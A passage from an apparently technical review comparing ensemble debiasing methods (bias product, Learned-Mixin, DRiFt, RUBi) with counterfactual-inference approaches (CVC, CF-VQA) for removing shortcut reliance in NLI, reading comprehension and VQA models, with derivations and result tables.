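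The arrows from the label fit natural language inference fairly well. When crowdworkers have to write a contradiction and do so by negating the premise, the label causes the word "not" to appear. The independence is still doubtful, because "not" is also part of the sentence's meaning.

He and colleagues write their assumption in a form that would also suit a chain $b \rightarrow y \rightarrow g$, in which $b$ and $g$ are independent given $y$. The first arrow fits VQA, where the question comes before the answer, but the second would require the answer to produce the picture. A question that begins "Is the man" makes it likely that the picture shows a man, whether the answer is yes or no, so the question type and the picture are not independent given the answer. On VQA-CP v2 the bias product improves accuracy by less than one point.

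### When the assumption fails

Without the independence assumption, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid b, g) \;\propto\; p(y \mid b)\; p(g \mid y, b)$$

The frozen shortcut branch supplies the first factor, so training moves the robust branch towards the second factor, which still contains $b$. Training therefore rewards the robust branch for using the shortcut features to correct the shortcut branch where it is unreliable.

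To test this, Clark and colleagues built a synthetic dataset from MNLI by adding a token for one of the three labels to the start of each hypothesis. In 80% of the examples, the hypothesis ends with the marker "0" and the token matches the correct label nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, the marker is "1" and the token is random. The shortcut branch receives only the first token, so it can't distinguish the reliable tokens from the random ones.

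The token matches the label in about 79% of training examples, so a well-trained shortcut branch will assign the indicated label a probability of about 79%. When the marker is "1", the correct probability is one third. To bring the product down to that level, a robust branch with no other evidence would have to assign the indicated label only about 6%. When the marker is "0", the token is right more than 79% of the time, and the robust branch would have to assign the indicated label about 55%. A branch that ignored the token would assign the label 33% in both cases.

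The trained model behaved as predicted for the marker "1". It gave the indicated label 22.5% on average, whereas an unbiased model would give about 33%. The deviation is smaller than calculated, presumably because the model also uses the sentences themselves.

Clark and colleagues' remedy is Learned-Mixin, which lets the model decide for each example how much the shortcut branch should count:

$$\hat p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p^r_i + g(x)\,\log p^s_i\big)$$

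Here $g(x)$ is a weight, not the rest of the input. The network computes this non-negative weight from its last hidden layer and learns it together with everything else. A weight of 1 gives the bias product, and a weight of 0 switches the shortcut branch off. On the synthetic data, the weight was 0.00 when the token was random and averaged 1.91 when the token was informative. The robust branch then gave 34.5% to the label the token indicated, close to the correct value of one third.

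The table shows accuracy on test sets where the first token is random. In the Indicator data, the first token matches the label 80% of the time and there is no marker. In the Excluder data, it matches only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one label.

| Training | Indicator (%) | Excluder (%) | Dependent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
| Reweighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
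| Bias product | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned-Mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| Training on random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

The bias product and Learned-Mixin perform almost equally well when the assumption holds. When it doesn't, the bias product scores four points lower, though it is still much better than no debiasing.

Across the VQA-CP test data, the learned weight correlates strongly with how accurate the shortcut branch is likely to be. For example, the weight is 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", where the shortcut answer "no" is correct, and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?", where "no" isn't a sensible answer.

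### Reweighting, removal and residual fitting

Reweighting is the simpler baseline in the table. It trains the robust model by itself but multiplies the loss on each example by $1 - p^s_y$, where $p^s_y$ is the probability that the shortcut branch assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.8, the loss is multiplied by 0.2, and if it is 0.1, the loss is multiplied by 0.9.

The Excluder column shows the weakness of reweighting. If a token rules out one label, the shortcut branch gives each of the other two about 48.5%, and one of them is nearly always correct. Almost every example then has a weight near 0.5, and halving the loss on all of them has little effect on what the model learns. A model with no other evidence would learn to give the excluded label 5.5% instead of 3%. The bias product would raise that to one third, because it uses the probabilities of all the labels and not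 only the correct one.

DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"), a method from He and colleagues, trains the robust model to fit the residual left unexplained by a frozen shortcut model. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this amounts to adding the two models' scores before the softmax, so DRiFt has the same training objective as the bias product. Yu and colleagues nevertheless list the two as separate baselines. On their altered MCTest sets, DRiFt improves accuracy by 1.9 points on average and the bias product by 5.1. Since the two share an objective and the same design of shortcut branch, this gap probably reflects implementation details or chance.

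A cruder alternative is to delete every example that the shortcut model gets right. He and colleagues tried this with a shortcut model that represents each sentence as an unordered collection of words. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 54.9%, compared with 82.1% for DRiFt using the same shortcut model. Deleting the examples also reverses the pattern. If word matches never lead to the right answer in the remaining data, the model can learn to avoid them.

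Penalising a strategy helps only if the network can learn another one. The Decomposable Attention model compares the words of two sentences and ignores their order, so it can learn little beyond the unordered-word shortcut. With DRiFt, its accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, while BERT lost only 2.4 points. He and colleagues add that unordered words carry real information about meaning, so the method also penalises valid evidence.

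### How confident the shortcut branch should be

In the example of ten questions, the rises and falls of A's score cancelled because the shortcut branch gave A a probability of 0.8 and A was right eight times in ten. A model whose probabilities match its accuracy is called calibrated. Neural networks often aren't calibrated. If the shortcut branch isn't, we can calculate what a robust branch with no other evidence would learn about A. For comparison, ordinary training would teach the robust branch to give A a probability of 0.80, and a branch free of the shortcut would give A 0.33.

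| Shortcut branch's probability for A | Robust branch after reweighting | Robust branch after the bias product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The robust branch still learns much of the shortcut when the shortcut branch is underconfident, and learns to avoid the option that the shortcut favours when the shortcut branch is overconfident. Only the bias product with a calibrated shortcut branch reaches the target of 0.33. Reweighting misses the target even with a calibrated branch, and would reach it only by coincidence at some higher level of confidence.

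Learned-Mixin can adjust the shortcut branch's confidence with a weight that sharpens or flattens its probabilities. With a weight of 2, probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. But the network can also set the weight to zero and learn the shortcut in the robust branch, which debiasing is meant to prevent. Clark and colleagues saw this happen on one version of Adversarial SQuAD, where the weight averaged only 0.13 and the model did no better than without debiasing.

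They therefore add a penalty to the loss:

$$R = w\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\,\log p^s)\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and low when they are concentrated on one answer. $w$ sets the strength of the penalty, which increases the loss when the shortcut branch is switched off. In the same SQuAD experiment, adding the penalty raised the average weight from 0.13 to 5.16. F1 on AddSent rose from 42.3 to 51.8, but F1 on the ordinary questions fell from 80.4 to 75.9.

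Clark and colleagues attribute the high weight to the weakness of the shortcut model, which gives every word in a sentence the same score and so needs scaling up. That is reasonable, but the penalty rewards confidence whether or not the shortcut is right. It can easily push the model into the bottom row of the table, where the robust branch avoids the shortcut's answer. Such a model would do well on a test where that answer is usually wrong, and they chose the strength of the penalty using the test data.

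### RUBi

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, designed a similar method for VQA. A question-only branch computes a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the network multiplies its own score for the answer by this number:

$$h(z_q, z_k) = z_k\, \sigma(z_q)$$

Here $z_k$ is the score from the main network, which receives both the image and the question, and $\sigma(z_q)$ is called the mask. In their example, the question is about the color of a banana, and the mask for "yellow" is 0.8, higher than for the other colors. If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06. If the banana is green, the mask raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20.

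This matches the logic of the bias product, but multiplying scores is less reliable than multiplying probabilities because scores can be negative. When a score is negative, a lower mask raises it instead of lowering it. A score of −4 becomes −3.2 with a mask of 0.8 but −0.4 with a mask of 0.1. Yu and colleagues multiply probabilities in CVC to avoid this reversal.

A higher loss also doesn't guarantee that the network learns more about the correct answer. In the green banana example, the probability of "green" falls from about 0.5 to 0.3, so its shortfall from 1 grows from 0.5 to 0.7. But the mask also multiplies the size of the training step, so the score of "green" rises faster than in ordinary training only if its mask is above about 0.7. Much of the correction may instead come from lowering the score of "yellow".

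RUBi trains the main network and the question-only branch together. The loss on the masked prediction updates the main network, the question encoder they share, and the layers that produce the mask. A second loss trains the question-only branch to predict the answer from the question alone, but it doesn't update the shared encoder, so that the encoder won't learn the shortcut directly. The mask is therefore partly an estimate of what the question reveals about the answer and partly the result of training to make the masked prediction accurate.

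### How CVC trains its branches

CVC also trains its branches together, and each shortcut branch has its own loss. Only the robust branch updates the shared lower layers, for the same reason that RUBi restricts what can update its encoder. Unlike in RUBi, the loss on the combined prediction doesn't update the shortcut branches.

The way CVC combines the branches differs more from its predecessors. Yu and colleagues treat the product of the two probabilities as a score, to which they apply softmax again:

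$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \mathrm{softmax}\big(p^r_i\, p^s_i\big)_{i=y}$$

The bias product applies softmax to the logarithms of the probabilities. Leaving out the logarithms removes most of the effect that makes ensemble debiasing work. Each option's score is then the product of the two branches' probabilities, which lies between 0 and 1, so with three options no answer can get a combined probability above 0.58. The loss therefore stays substantial even when the shortcut branch is certain and correct. The factor $p^s_i$ also scales the training signal that the robust branch receives for option $i$. A correct option to which the shortcut branch gives 0.1 gets a weak signal, although it is the one the robust branch most needs to learn.

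In the example with ten questions, CVC's loss raises the correct option's score by 0.12 when the shortcut is right and by 0.05 when it is wrong. With the bias product, the rises are 0.20 and 0.90. Over all ten questions, the increases in A's score exceed the decreases by about six to one, compared with eight to one in ordinary training and one to one with the bias product. A robust branch with no other evidence would eventually give A a probability of 1. If the code follows the printed formula, CVC's loss does little to keep the shortcut out of the robust branch, and CVC's gains on altered questions must come mostly from something else.

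For SQuAD, where CVC has two shortcut branches, Yu and colleagues compare three versions of the loss. One adds up the products from both branches and applies a single softmax. Another computes a separate loss for each shortcut branch and adds the losses. The version they adopt also gives each of these losses a weight, which is higher for the shortcut branch that does worse on the example. If the branches' own losses are 0.2 and 2.3, for instance, the weights are about 0.11 and 0.89. The F1 scores, using the robust branch alone, are:

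| Loss for the robust branch | Ordinary questions | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddVerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax over the summed products | 72.4 | 45.9 | 54.9 | 42.6 |
| Separate losses, no weights | 86.5 | 53.5 | 63.2 | 46.7 |
| Separate losses, weighted | 86.6 | 56.3 | 66.2 | 51.5 |

The drop to 72.4 comes from the single softmax rather than the missing weights, since separate losses without weights still reach 86.5. The weights add about three to five points on the altered questions.

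Yu and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because the single softmax may make the robust branch focus only on hard examples. The printed formulas don't support this. In a passage of 150 words, every candidate has a combined probability of less than 5% under either formula, so the shortfall of the correct word is always close to 1. The two unweighted losses therefore produce nearly the same training steps and shouldn't lead to F1 scores 14 points apart. Either the code differs from the formulas or the training was unstable, and both make it harder to tell which part of CVC's training makes it robust.

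### How CF-VQA trains its branches

Niu and colleagues follow RUBi's training but add an image-only branch. Apart from fitting the constant $c$, they minimise the sum of three losses, one each for the combined scores, the question branch and the image branch.

Their two fusion functions, SUM and Harmonic, are closer to the bias product than CVC's formula. With SUM, softmax makes an answer's probability proportional to $\sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k)$. When the sum is well below zero, $\sigma$ behaves like the exponential function, and the result is the product of the three branches' probabilities. If the question branch gives the correct answer a high enough score, $\sigma$ is nearly flat and the joint branch learns almost nothing from the example. The same happens in the bias product when the shortcut branch is confident.

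Harmonic makes the probability proportional to $Z/(1+Z)$, where $Z = \sigma(z_q)\,\sigma(z_v)\,\sigma(z_k)$. For small $Z$ this is approximately $Z$, which is again a product with one factor per branch. The same mechanism that Clark and colleagues used keeps the shortcut out of the joint branch, and it likewise depends on how independent the branches' evidence is and how well calibrated the branches are.

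### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

These methods all require knowing the shortcut well enough to build a model or branch for it. Two later papers drop this requirement by using a poor model of the task as the shortcut model. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses a model trained on very little data, and *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) uses a very small one. Both rely on the observation that networks tend to learn simple surface patterns first.

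Utama and colleagues checked this by adding a token naming a label, usually the correct one, to 30% of the MNLI training examples. Early in training, BERT got nearly every test example right when the token was correct and nearly every one wrong when it was not. Their method trains a copy of the main model for several passes on a small random sample, such as 2,000 examples, and applies it to the rest of the training data. Examples that the copy gets right with high confidence probably contain a shortcut.

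Utama and colleagues want this model to be overconfident. A copy trained for a single pass over 5,000 examples gave most of its predictions a probability of around 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing, so it would hardly have changed the loss. But an overconfident shortcut model also teaches the robust model to avoid the shortcut's answer, as described earlier. Utama and colleagues also propose annealing, mainly to recover the training signal from the examples that the method plays down. They raise the shortcut probabilities to a power that falls from 1 towards a lower value as training proceeds, then rescale them to sum to 1. A power of 0.5 turns 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 into about 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. Annealing therefore also reduces the overconfidence, though the schedule isn't designed to calibrate the probabilities.

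With the bias product, their method raises accuracy on HANS, the test of word overlap, from 61.5% to 68.5%. A hand-built overlap model gives 67.9%, so knowing the shortcut offers no advantage here. The results for detecting duplicate questions are less reassuring. On PAWS, a test set of question pairs that share most of their words, the score on non-duplicate pairs rises from 17.6 to 69.4, but the score on duplicates falls from 48.7 to 44.1.

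Sanh and colleagues trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to their main model's 110 million, on the full dataset. They then examined the 1,000 MNLI training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong. It had predicted contradiction in 46% of them, nearly always with a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment in 51%, mostly with many shared words. Earlier researchers had found these two shortcuts by hand.

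The gain on HANS is smaller than it first appears. Half of its pairs are entailments and half are not.

| Training of the main model | MNLI (%) | HANS, entailment (%) | HANS, not entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 |
| Bias product | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 |
| Bias product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 |

The bias product raises accuracy by almost 30 points on the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer and lowers it by 17 points where the shortcut is right, so accuracy over all of HANS rises from about 62% to 69%. Part of the change comes from the model answering "entailment" less often in general. With the ordinary training loss added back, HANS accuracy is still 68%, and MNLI accuracy falls much less.

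A weak model can also learn valid evidence that is easy to pick up, and some of TinyBERT's 67% accuracy on MNLI must come from such evidence. The method discourages the main model from using this evidence as well as the shortcuts. Researchers can't draw the causal graph in advance, because they find out what the weak model relies on only by looking at its mistakes.

Ensemble debiasing also needs training examples where the shortcut fails, whether or not anyone has identified the shortcut. He and colleagues added a token to SNLI examples that indicated a label, and varied how often that label was correct. When it was correct in 90% of the training examples, ordinary training lost about 20 points of accuracy on a test set with random tokens, while DRiFt lost at most about 5. If the token is always correct, a good shortcut model predicts every training label correctly, and the robust model has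 nothing to learn. He and colleagues conclude that correcting such a bias requires more information, such as new or altered examples.

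## Where counterfactual inference and ensemble debiasing coincide and differ

CVC and CF-VQA train their branches in much the same way as ensemble debiasing, so any real difference should be in the rule that picks the answer at test time. Ensemble methods use only the robust branch, while CF-VQA also keeps the shortcut branch and subtracts its effect. CVC has one rule of each kind, CVC-IV and CVC-MV.

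### Dropping the shortcut branch already gives the NIE

Niu and colleagues show that RUBi and Learned-Mixin already rank answers by the natural indirect effect (NIE), the effect of switching the mediator on while the shortcut stays muted. RUBi trains with the fused score $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$, where $z_k$ comes from the main network and $z_q$ from the question-only branch. With the same constant $c$ for every muted score, the NIE is

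$$z_k\,\sigma(c) - c\,\sigma(c) = \sigma(c)\,(z_k - c)$$

Both $c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the same for every answer, and $\sigma(c)$ is positive, so the answer with the highest NIE is the one with the highest $z_k$. RUBi picks this same answer at test time.

For VQA, Learned-Mixin's fused score is $\log\sigma(z_k) + g(k)\,\log\sigma(z_q)$, with a weight $g(k)$ that the network computes from its joint representation $k$ of image and question. The NIE is

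$$\log\sigma(z_k) + g(k)\log\sigma(c) - \big[\log\sigma(c) + g(k^*)\log\sigma(c)\big]$$

The weight varies between examples but is the same for all answers within an example. Only the first term affects the ranking, so Learned-Mixin also picks the answer with the highest $z_k$.

The argument extends beyond these two methods to any fusion function $h(z_q, z_k)$ that increases with $z_k$. The NIE is $h(c, z_k) - h(c, c)$. The subtracted term is the same for every answer, so the NIE ranks answers in the order of $z_k$. Every ensemble method with such a function therefore ranks answers by the NIE, whether or not it was designed with causality in mind. CVC-IV is another example, which Yu and colleagues describe as equivalent to normal inference on the robust model, "similar to existing works such as Learned-Mixin".

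### When subtraction changes the answer

The total indirect effect (TIE) leaves the shortcut active in both terms of the subtraction. For the bias product, whose fused score is a sum of log probabilities, it is

$$\big(\log p^r_i + \log p^s_i\big) - \big(\log c + \log p^s_i\big) = \log p^r_i - \log c$$

The shortcut cancels, so the TIE gives the same answer as the robust branch alone. The same is true of DRiFt, which adds the scores of the two models. For these methods, keeping the shortcut branch at test time and subtracting its effect would not change the answer.

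The table compares the fusion functions. It leaves out terms that are the same for every answer, and shows SUM, one of CF-VQA's two fusion functions, without its image branch.

| Method | Fused score | NIE ranks answers by | TIE ranks answers by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias product, DRiFt | $\log p^r + \log p^s$ | $p^r$ | $p^r$ |
| Learned-Mixin | $\log p^r + g\log p^s$ | $p^r$ | $\log p^r + (g - c_g)\log p^s$ |
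| RUBi | $z_k\,\sigma(z_q)$ | $z_k$ | $(z_k - c)\,\sigma(z_q)$ |
| CVC | $p^r p^s$ | $p^r$ | $(p^r - c)\,p^s$ |
| SUM | $\log\sigma(z_q + z_k)$ | $z_k$ | $\log\sigma(z_q + z_k) - \log\sigma(z_q + c)$ |

Learned-Mixin adds its scores, but muting the joint representation also replaces the weight $g$ with a constant $c_g$, so subtracting the muted score leaves a shortcut term weighted by $g - c_g$. Support from the shortcut counts against an answer when $c_g$ is larger than $g$, and still counts partly in its favour when $c_g$ is smaller. The gain of more than eight points that Niu and colleagues found with the best $c_g$ comes entirely from this term.

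Even for the bias product, the cancellation depends on subtracting log scores. Suppose we subtract probabilities instead. The fused probability of option $i$ is $p^r_i p^s_i / S$, where $S = \sum_j p^r_j p^s_j$. With the robust branch muted, it is just $p^s_i$. The difference is

$$\frac{p^r_i\,p^s_i}{S} - p^s_i = \frac{(p^r_i - S)\,p^s_i}{S}$$

This ranks the options exactly as CVC-MV would with $c = S$. If the robust branch gives three options 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 and the shortcut branch gives them 0.15, 0.75 and 0.10, then $S$ is about 0.38. Subtracting log scores picks the first option, while subtracting probabilities picks the second, which the shortcut branch scores highest. The network, the graph and the muted values are the same in both cases, so the causal graph doesn't determine which scale to use, even though that choice decides whether the shortcut affects the answer.

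With SUM, the answer with the highest TIE can differ from the one that both branches score highest. If the question branch in a yes/no example gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of −1, the joint branch gives "no" 2 and "yes" 1.5, and the null score is 0, then the TIE is about 0.11 for "no" and 0.84 for "yes". The rule therefore selects "yes". The TIE for "no" is small because "no" already had a high score from the question alone, so the joint branch could add little to it.

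### What subtraction adds on VQA-CP

To isolate the effect of the test-time rule, Niu and colleagues trained CF-VQA networks and tested them on VQA-CP v2 both with the joint branch alone and with the subtraction. They did this for three base networks: SAN (Stacked Attention Networks), UpDn (which attends to detected objects in the image), and S-MRL (the network from the RUBi paper).

| Base network and fusion function | No debiasing (%) | Joint branch alone (%) | With subtraction (%) |
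|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, Harmonic | 33.18 | 45.89 | 48.10 |
| SAN, SUM | 33.18 | 43.98 | 50.15 |
| UpDn, Harmonic | 37.69 | 47.97 | 49.74 |
| UpDn, SUM | 37.69 | 47.29 | 53.55 |
| S-MRL, Harmonic | 37.09 | 49.37 | 51.27 |
| S-MRL, SUM | 37.09 | 48.27 | 55.05 |

In all six rows, most of the improvement comes from the training, which accounts for just over 60% of the total with SUM and about 85% with Harmonic. The subtraction adds between 1.8 and 6.8 points. The smallest gain is slightly below the paper's claim of "over 2%" for Harmonic in every case. Even the small gains are well above the variation between runs, which is 0.1 to 0.3 points for the UpDn and S-MRL networks with subtraction.

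The comparison changes slightly more than the subtraction, because the full rule also restores the image branch. The researchers repeated the experiment without an image branch. With S-MRL and SUM, accuracy rose from 49.42% to 54.52%, and it also rose in the other five cases. Without the image branch, a plain sum of the scores would give no gain, because the question's score would cancel. The 5.1 points must therefore come from the curve of $\log\sigma$, which also produced the "yes" in the invented example.

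RUBi's accuracy rises by a similar amount, from 47.11% to 54.69%, when TIE replaces NIE. The replacement requires changing a few lines of code and learning one constant. Accuracy rises from 68.65% to 89.90% on yes/no questions and from 20.28% to 32.39% on number questions, but falls from 43.18% to 42.01% on all other questions. The variation between runs also nearly doubles, from 0.51 to 0.98 points.

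Harmonic with UpDn is an exception on the older VQA-CP v1, where subtraction lowers accuracy from 55.75% to 55.16%. Accuracy still rises slightly on yes/no questions but drops from 24.72% to 16.14% on number questions. Without the image branch, subtraction raises this combination's overall accuracy from 54.13% to 56.19%. Subtraction helps in 23 of 24 comparisons across both versions of the benchmark, with and without the image branch.

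On v1, the subtraction improves accuracy more when the joint branch alone is less accurate. With SUM, it adds 14.5 points to SAN (38.34% from the joint branch alone), 7.6 to S-MRL (49.44%) and 4.6 to UpDn (52.78%). With Harmonic, the gains also shrink as the joint branch's accuracy rises. This is probably because the subtraction corrects for shortcuts that training failed to keep out of the joint branch. However, three networks are few, and the v2 results don't show the same pattern.

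The subtraction also puts CF-VQA ahead of the ensemble methods. With UpDn, its joint branch alone scores about one point less than Learned-Mixin's 48.78%. With subtraction, CF-VQA reaches 49.74% using Harmonic and 53.55% using SUM. Learned-Mixin with the entropy penalty reaches 52.01% by ordinary inference, but its accuracy on VQA v2, the ordinary split, is only 56.35%, compared with 63.54% for CF-VQA with SUM. So the causal framework led to a test-time rule that does better on this benchmark. It is harder to tell whether the model relies less on shortcuts, because on a yes/no question, rejecting the usual training answer leaves only one alternative.

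### The altered questions in the CVC experiments

Yu and colleagues compare CVC with ensemble methods on test questions that they altered to defeat word matching. For multiple-choice reading they made four sets:

- **Add1Truth2Opt** replaces one wrong option with the correct answer to another question about the same passage. For the question of why Anna went to Leeds, "to start a new job" might become "by train".
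- **Add2Truth2Opt** does this to two wrong options.
- **Add1Pas2Opt** replaces a wrong option with a random sentence from the passage. The sentence may share only very common words and punctuation with the correct option.
- **Add1Ent2Pas** leaves the options alone and changes the passage. It takes a wrong option that contains a name or similar item, swaps each such item for another of the same type, and adds the result to the end of the passage. If a wrong option were "to meet Tom in York", the passage might end with "to meet Peter in Hull".

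All four make a wrong option match the passage better. CVC's shortcut branch, which receives only the passage and the options, can learn this kind of matching.

For SQuAD, the CVC paper uses AddSent and AddOneSent, both from Jia and Liang, and its own AddVerb. A linguist wrote each AddVerb sentence by replacing the question's verb with an antonym or an unrelated verb, making up an answer of the right type, and combining the two into a statement. In one passage, Luther regards Christ's life as an illustration of the Ten Commandments. After the linguist added a sentence containing "a dark story", BERT gave that as its answer, while both CVC rules still gave the correct one, "illustration".

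### CVC against the ensemble methods

The table shows the average gain over the smaller BERT model on the altered sets, in accuracy points for the multiple-choice datasets and F1 points for SQuAD.

| Method | MCTest | DREAM | RACE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC-IV | 6.4 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| CVC-MV | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Bias product | 5.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Learned-Mixin | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
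| DRiFt | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

Three of these printed averages don't match the detailed results in the same paper. From those results, the gain on RACE should be 1.5 for DRiFt and 0.7 for the bias product, and Learned-Mixin's gain on SQuAD should be 2.8. With these corrections, CVC-IV still leads on MCTest, DREAM and SQuAD, and DRiFt is still marginally ahead on RACE.

CVC-IV uses the robust branch alone, as the other three methods do, so its lead must come from the fusion function, the losses, the design of the branches, or chance, and not from counterfactual inference. CVC-MV is the rule that subtracts something, and it does no better than CVC-IV on any of the four datasets.

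The comparison on the multiple-choice datasets is reasonably fair, since all the methods use the same shortcut branch. DRiFt and the bias product have the same training objective, yet the bias product scores 3.2 points higher on MCTest and DRiFt scores 2.6 points higher on DREAM. These gaps give a rough idea of how much the results can vary for reasons unrelated to the method. CVC-IV's lead over the better of the two is smaller, at 1.3 points on MCTest and 0.6 on DREAM.

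Results also differ widely between the altered sets, which the averages do not show. On the MCTest questions with an extra sentence in the passage, the bias product scores 65.5% and CVC-IV 59.9%. On those with a passage sentence copied into the options, CVC-IV scores 28.7%, only a little better than guessing, and the bias product 22.8%.

On SQuAD, the methods use different shortcut branches. Yu and colleagues kept the single sentence-scoring branch from Clark and colleagues for the bias product and Learned-Mixin. CVC has two branches, and the one without the question's verbs matches the AddVerb test, which puts the other two methods at a disadvantage there. CVC-IV leads the bias product by 4.2 points on AddVerb but only 0.5 on AddOneSent.

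DRiFt is a better comparison because it uses the same two branches as CVC, and CVC-IV still scores 2.1 points higher. But CVC also weights its branch losses. Without these weights, its average gain is 3.1 points, less than that of either DRiFt or the bias product. The weights are a sensible training device, but they don't follow from the causal graph.

Using a larger model helps more than CVC does. Without any debiasing, the larger version of BERT beats the smaller one by 7.9 points on the altered MCTest questions, 4.5 on DREAM, 7.9 on RACE and 8.7 on SQuAD. Each gain is larger than CVC-IV's on the smaller model. CVC-IV still adds 7.6 points to the larger model on MCTest, but only 1.6 to 2.8 on the other datasets.

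Subtraction has a clear advantage in only one of these experiments, which is outside question answering. Yu and colleagues trained CVC on MNLI and tested it on HANS, which exposes reliance on word overlap. The shortcut branch received only the words shared by the two sentences in each pair.

| Method | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without debiasing | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
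| Bias product | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| DRiFt, best of three versions | 81.7 | 68.7 |
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| CVC-IV | 82.9 | 70.0 |
| CVC-MV | 83.0 | 71.5 |

CVC-MV beats CVC-IV by 1.5 points with the same trained branches. The comparison with the other methods is less controlled, because the scores for reweighting, the bias product and Learned-Mixin match those in the paper by Clark and colleagues, whose shortcut model used five hand-made measures of overlap instead of the shared words. Clark and colleagues also noticed high variance between runs of BERT on HANS, so a difference of one or two points means little without repeated runs.

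### Does the causal account explain anything?

Yu and colleagues say that their multi-branch training is not new. They present the causal analysis as their main contribution and treat the ensemble methods as implementations of it. In their view, it was unclear why ensemble training leads to robust inference. They consider CVC-IV more explainable than Learned-Mixin, which they call heuristic.

The causal account describes methods that look quite different in the same terms, and shows that discarding a branch is only one possible test-time rule. Niu and colleagues used it to find another rule, subtracting the question branch's score, which improved the existing method RUBi. Mediation analysis gave a reason to try this subtraction, though someone could have tried it without knowing the analysis.

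Clark and colleagues derived the bias product from Bayes' rule, stated the independence assumption it needs, and built a dataset that violates the assumption, where the bias product failed as they expected. It is therefore unfair to call their ensemble debiasing merely heuristic. Learned-Mixin is less principled because its weight isn't derived, but they introduced it to address that failure. The derivation of CVC-IV yields no comparable prediction of failure.

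The causal argument also does not explain why the robust branch should learn reasoning and leave the shortcut to the other branch. It shows that using the robust branch alone measures that branch's effect, which would be true whatever the branch had learned. CVC relies on the training procedure of earlier work to produce this division. CVC-IV, the bias product, DRiFt and Learned-Mixin all rank answers by the NIE, but their average gains on MCTest range from 1.8 to 6.4 points, so the NIE cannot explain why some ensemble methods work better than others.

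I think the objection that the causal account renames an existing procedure is largely right for CVC-IV. It is weaker against the TIE, which is a different rule and gives different answers. Niu and colleagues say they prefer the TIE because it keeps the question as useful context, but this reason doesn't fit their own SUM function well. With SUM, extra support from the question lowers the final score of any answer that the other branches support strongly.

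### Subtracting from a finished model

Other groups have since applied counterfactual inference to language tasks, though direct tests of CVC by outsiders seem to be rare. Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference*, tried CF-VQA's TIE with SUM fusion on natural language inference, fact verification and paraphrase detection. They also tried a simpler rule, which takes an ordinary model that someone has already trained and subtracts the output of a separate shortcut model:

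$$\text{score} = F_m(x) - c\,F_b(a)$$

Here $F_m$ is the main model, $x$ is the text, and $c$ is a constant that they fit on validation data. $F_b$ is a logistic regression on known shortcut features $a$, such as word overlap. They interpret the difference as the total effect of using the main model instead of the shortcut model. Counterfactual inference improved out-of-distribution results in all their settings, and the simple difference reduced bias more effectively than the TIE.

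This result is encouraging for subtraction because it was obtained by an independent group on other tasks, but it is less encouraging for mediation analysis because the better rule has no mediator, muted branch or fusion function.

The simple rule also turns out to be closely related to the bias product. Suppose both outputs are log probabilities and $c$ is 1. The bias product trains the robust branch so that $\log p^r + \log p^s$ matches the probabilities of the labels given the whole input. An ordinary model learns those same probabilities directly. If both learn perfectly, then

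$$\log p^r = \log p^m - \log p^s + \text{constant}$$

where $p^m$ comes from the ordinary model. Subtracting a shortcut model at test time therefore gives what the bias product would have learned in training. If word matching favours option A and is right eight times in ten, an ordinary model with no other evidence gives A a probability of 0.8. Dividing by the shortcut model's 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 leaves the three options equal, as the bias product does.

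Real models don't learn perfectly, so the two procedures can still give different results. An ordinary model may never learn to use the harder evidence if the shortcut already gives it a low loss, and subtraction can't recover what it never learned. But subtraction doesn't require retraining, so it works on someone else's model.

Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues also use mediation analysis to measure how much bias remains, which ensemble debiasing by itself doesn't do. For each example, they divide the probability of the class the shortcut favours by the highest probability among the other classes. They then average the relative change in this ratio when the main model is switched on. On a balanced test set, they interpret an average of zero as no bias.

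The idea is good, but averaging ratios is a mistake. A model that is equally good at recognising entailments and non-entailments might multiply the ratio by 4 on one half of the test set and divide it by 4 on the other. The average factor would then be 2.125, which falsely indicates a strong bias. Averaging the logarithms of the factors would give zero.

### From subtraction to intervention

The first author of CVC later took a different approach. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Training for Out-Of-Distribution Natural Language Understanding*, treat word overlap as a confounder instead of a direct path to the answer. Their method, Bottom-up Automatic Intervention (BAI), has no shortcut branch and subtracts nothing. It works as follows:

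1. Train an ordinary BERT model as a reference.
2. Sort the training examples into five groups, chosen so that the reference model is far too confident in some groups and not confident enough in others. Sort them again into two groups in the same way.
3. Train a new model with a separate classifier for each of the five groups on top of shared layers, with a penalty when the classifiers' weights differ.
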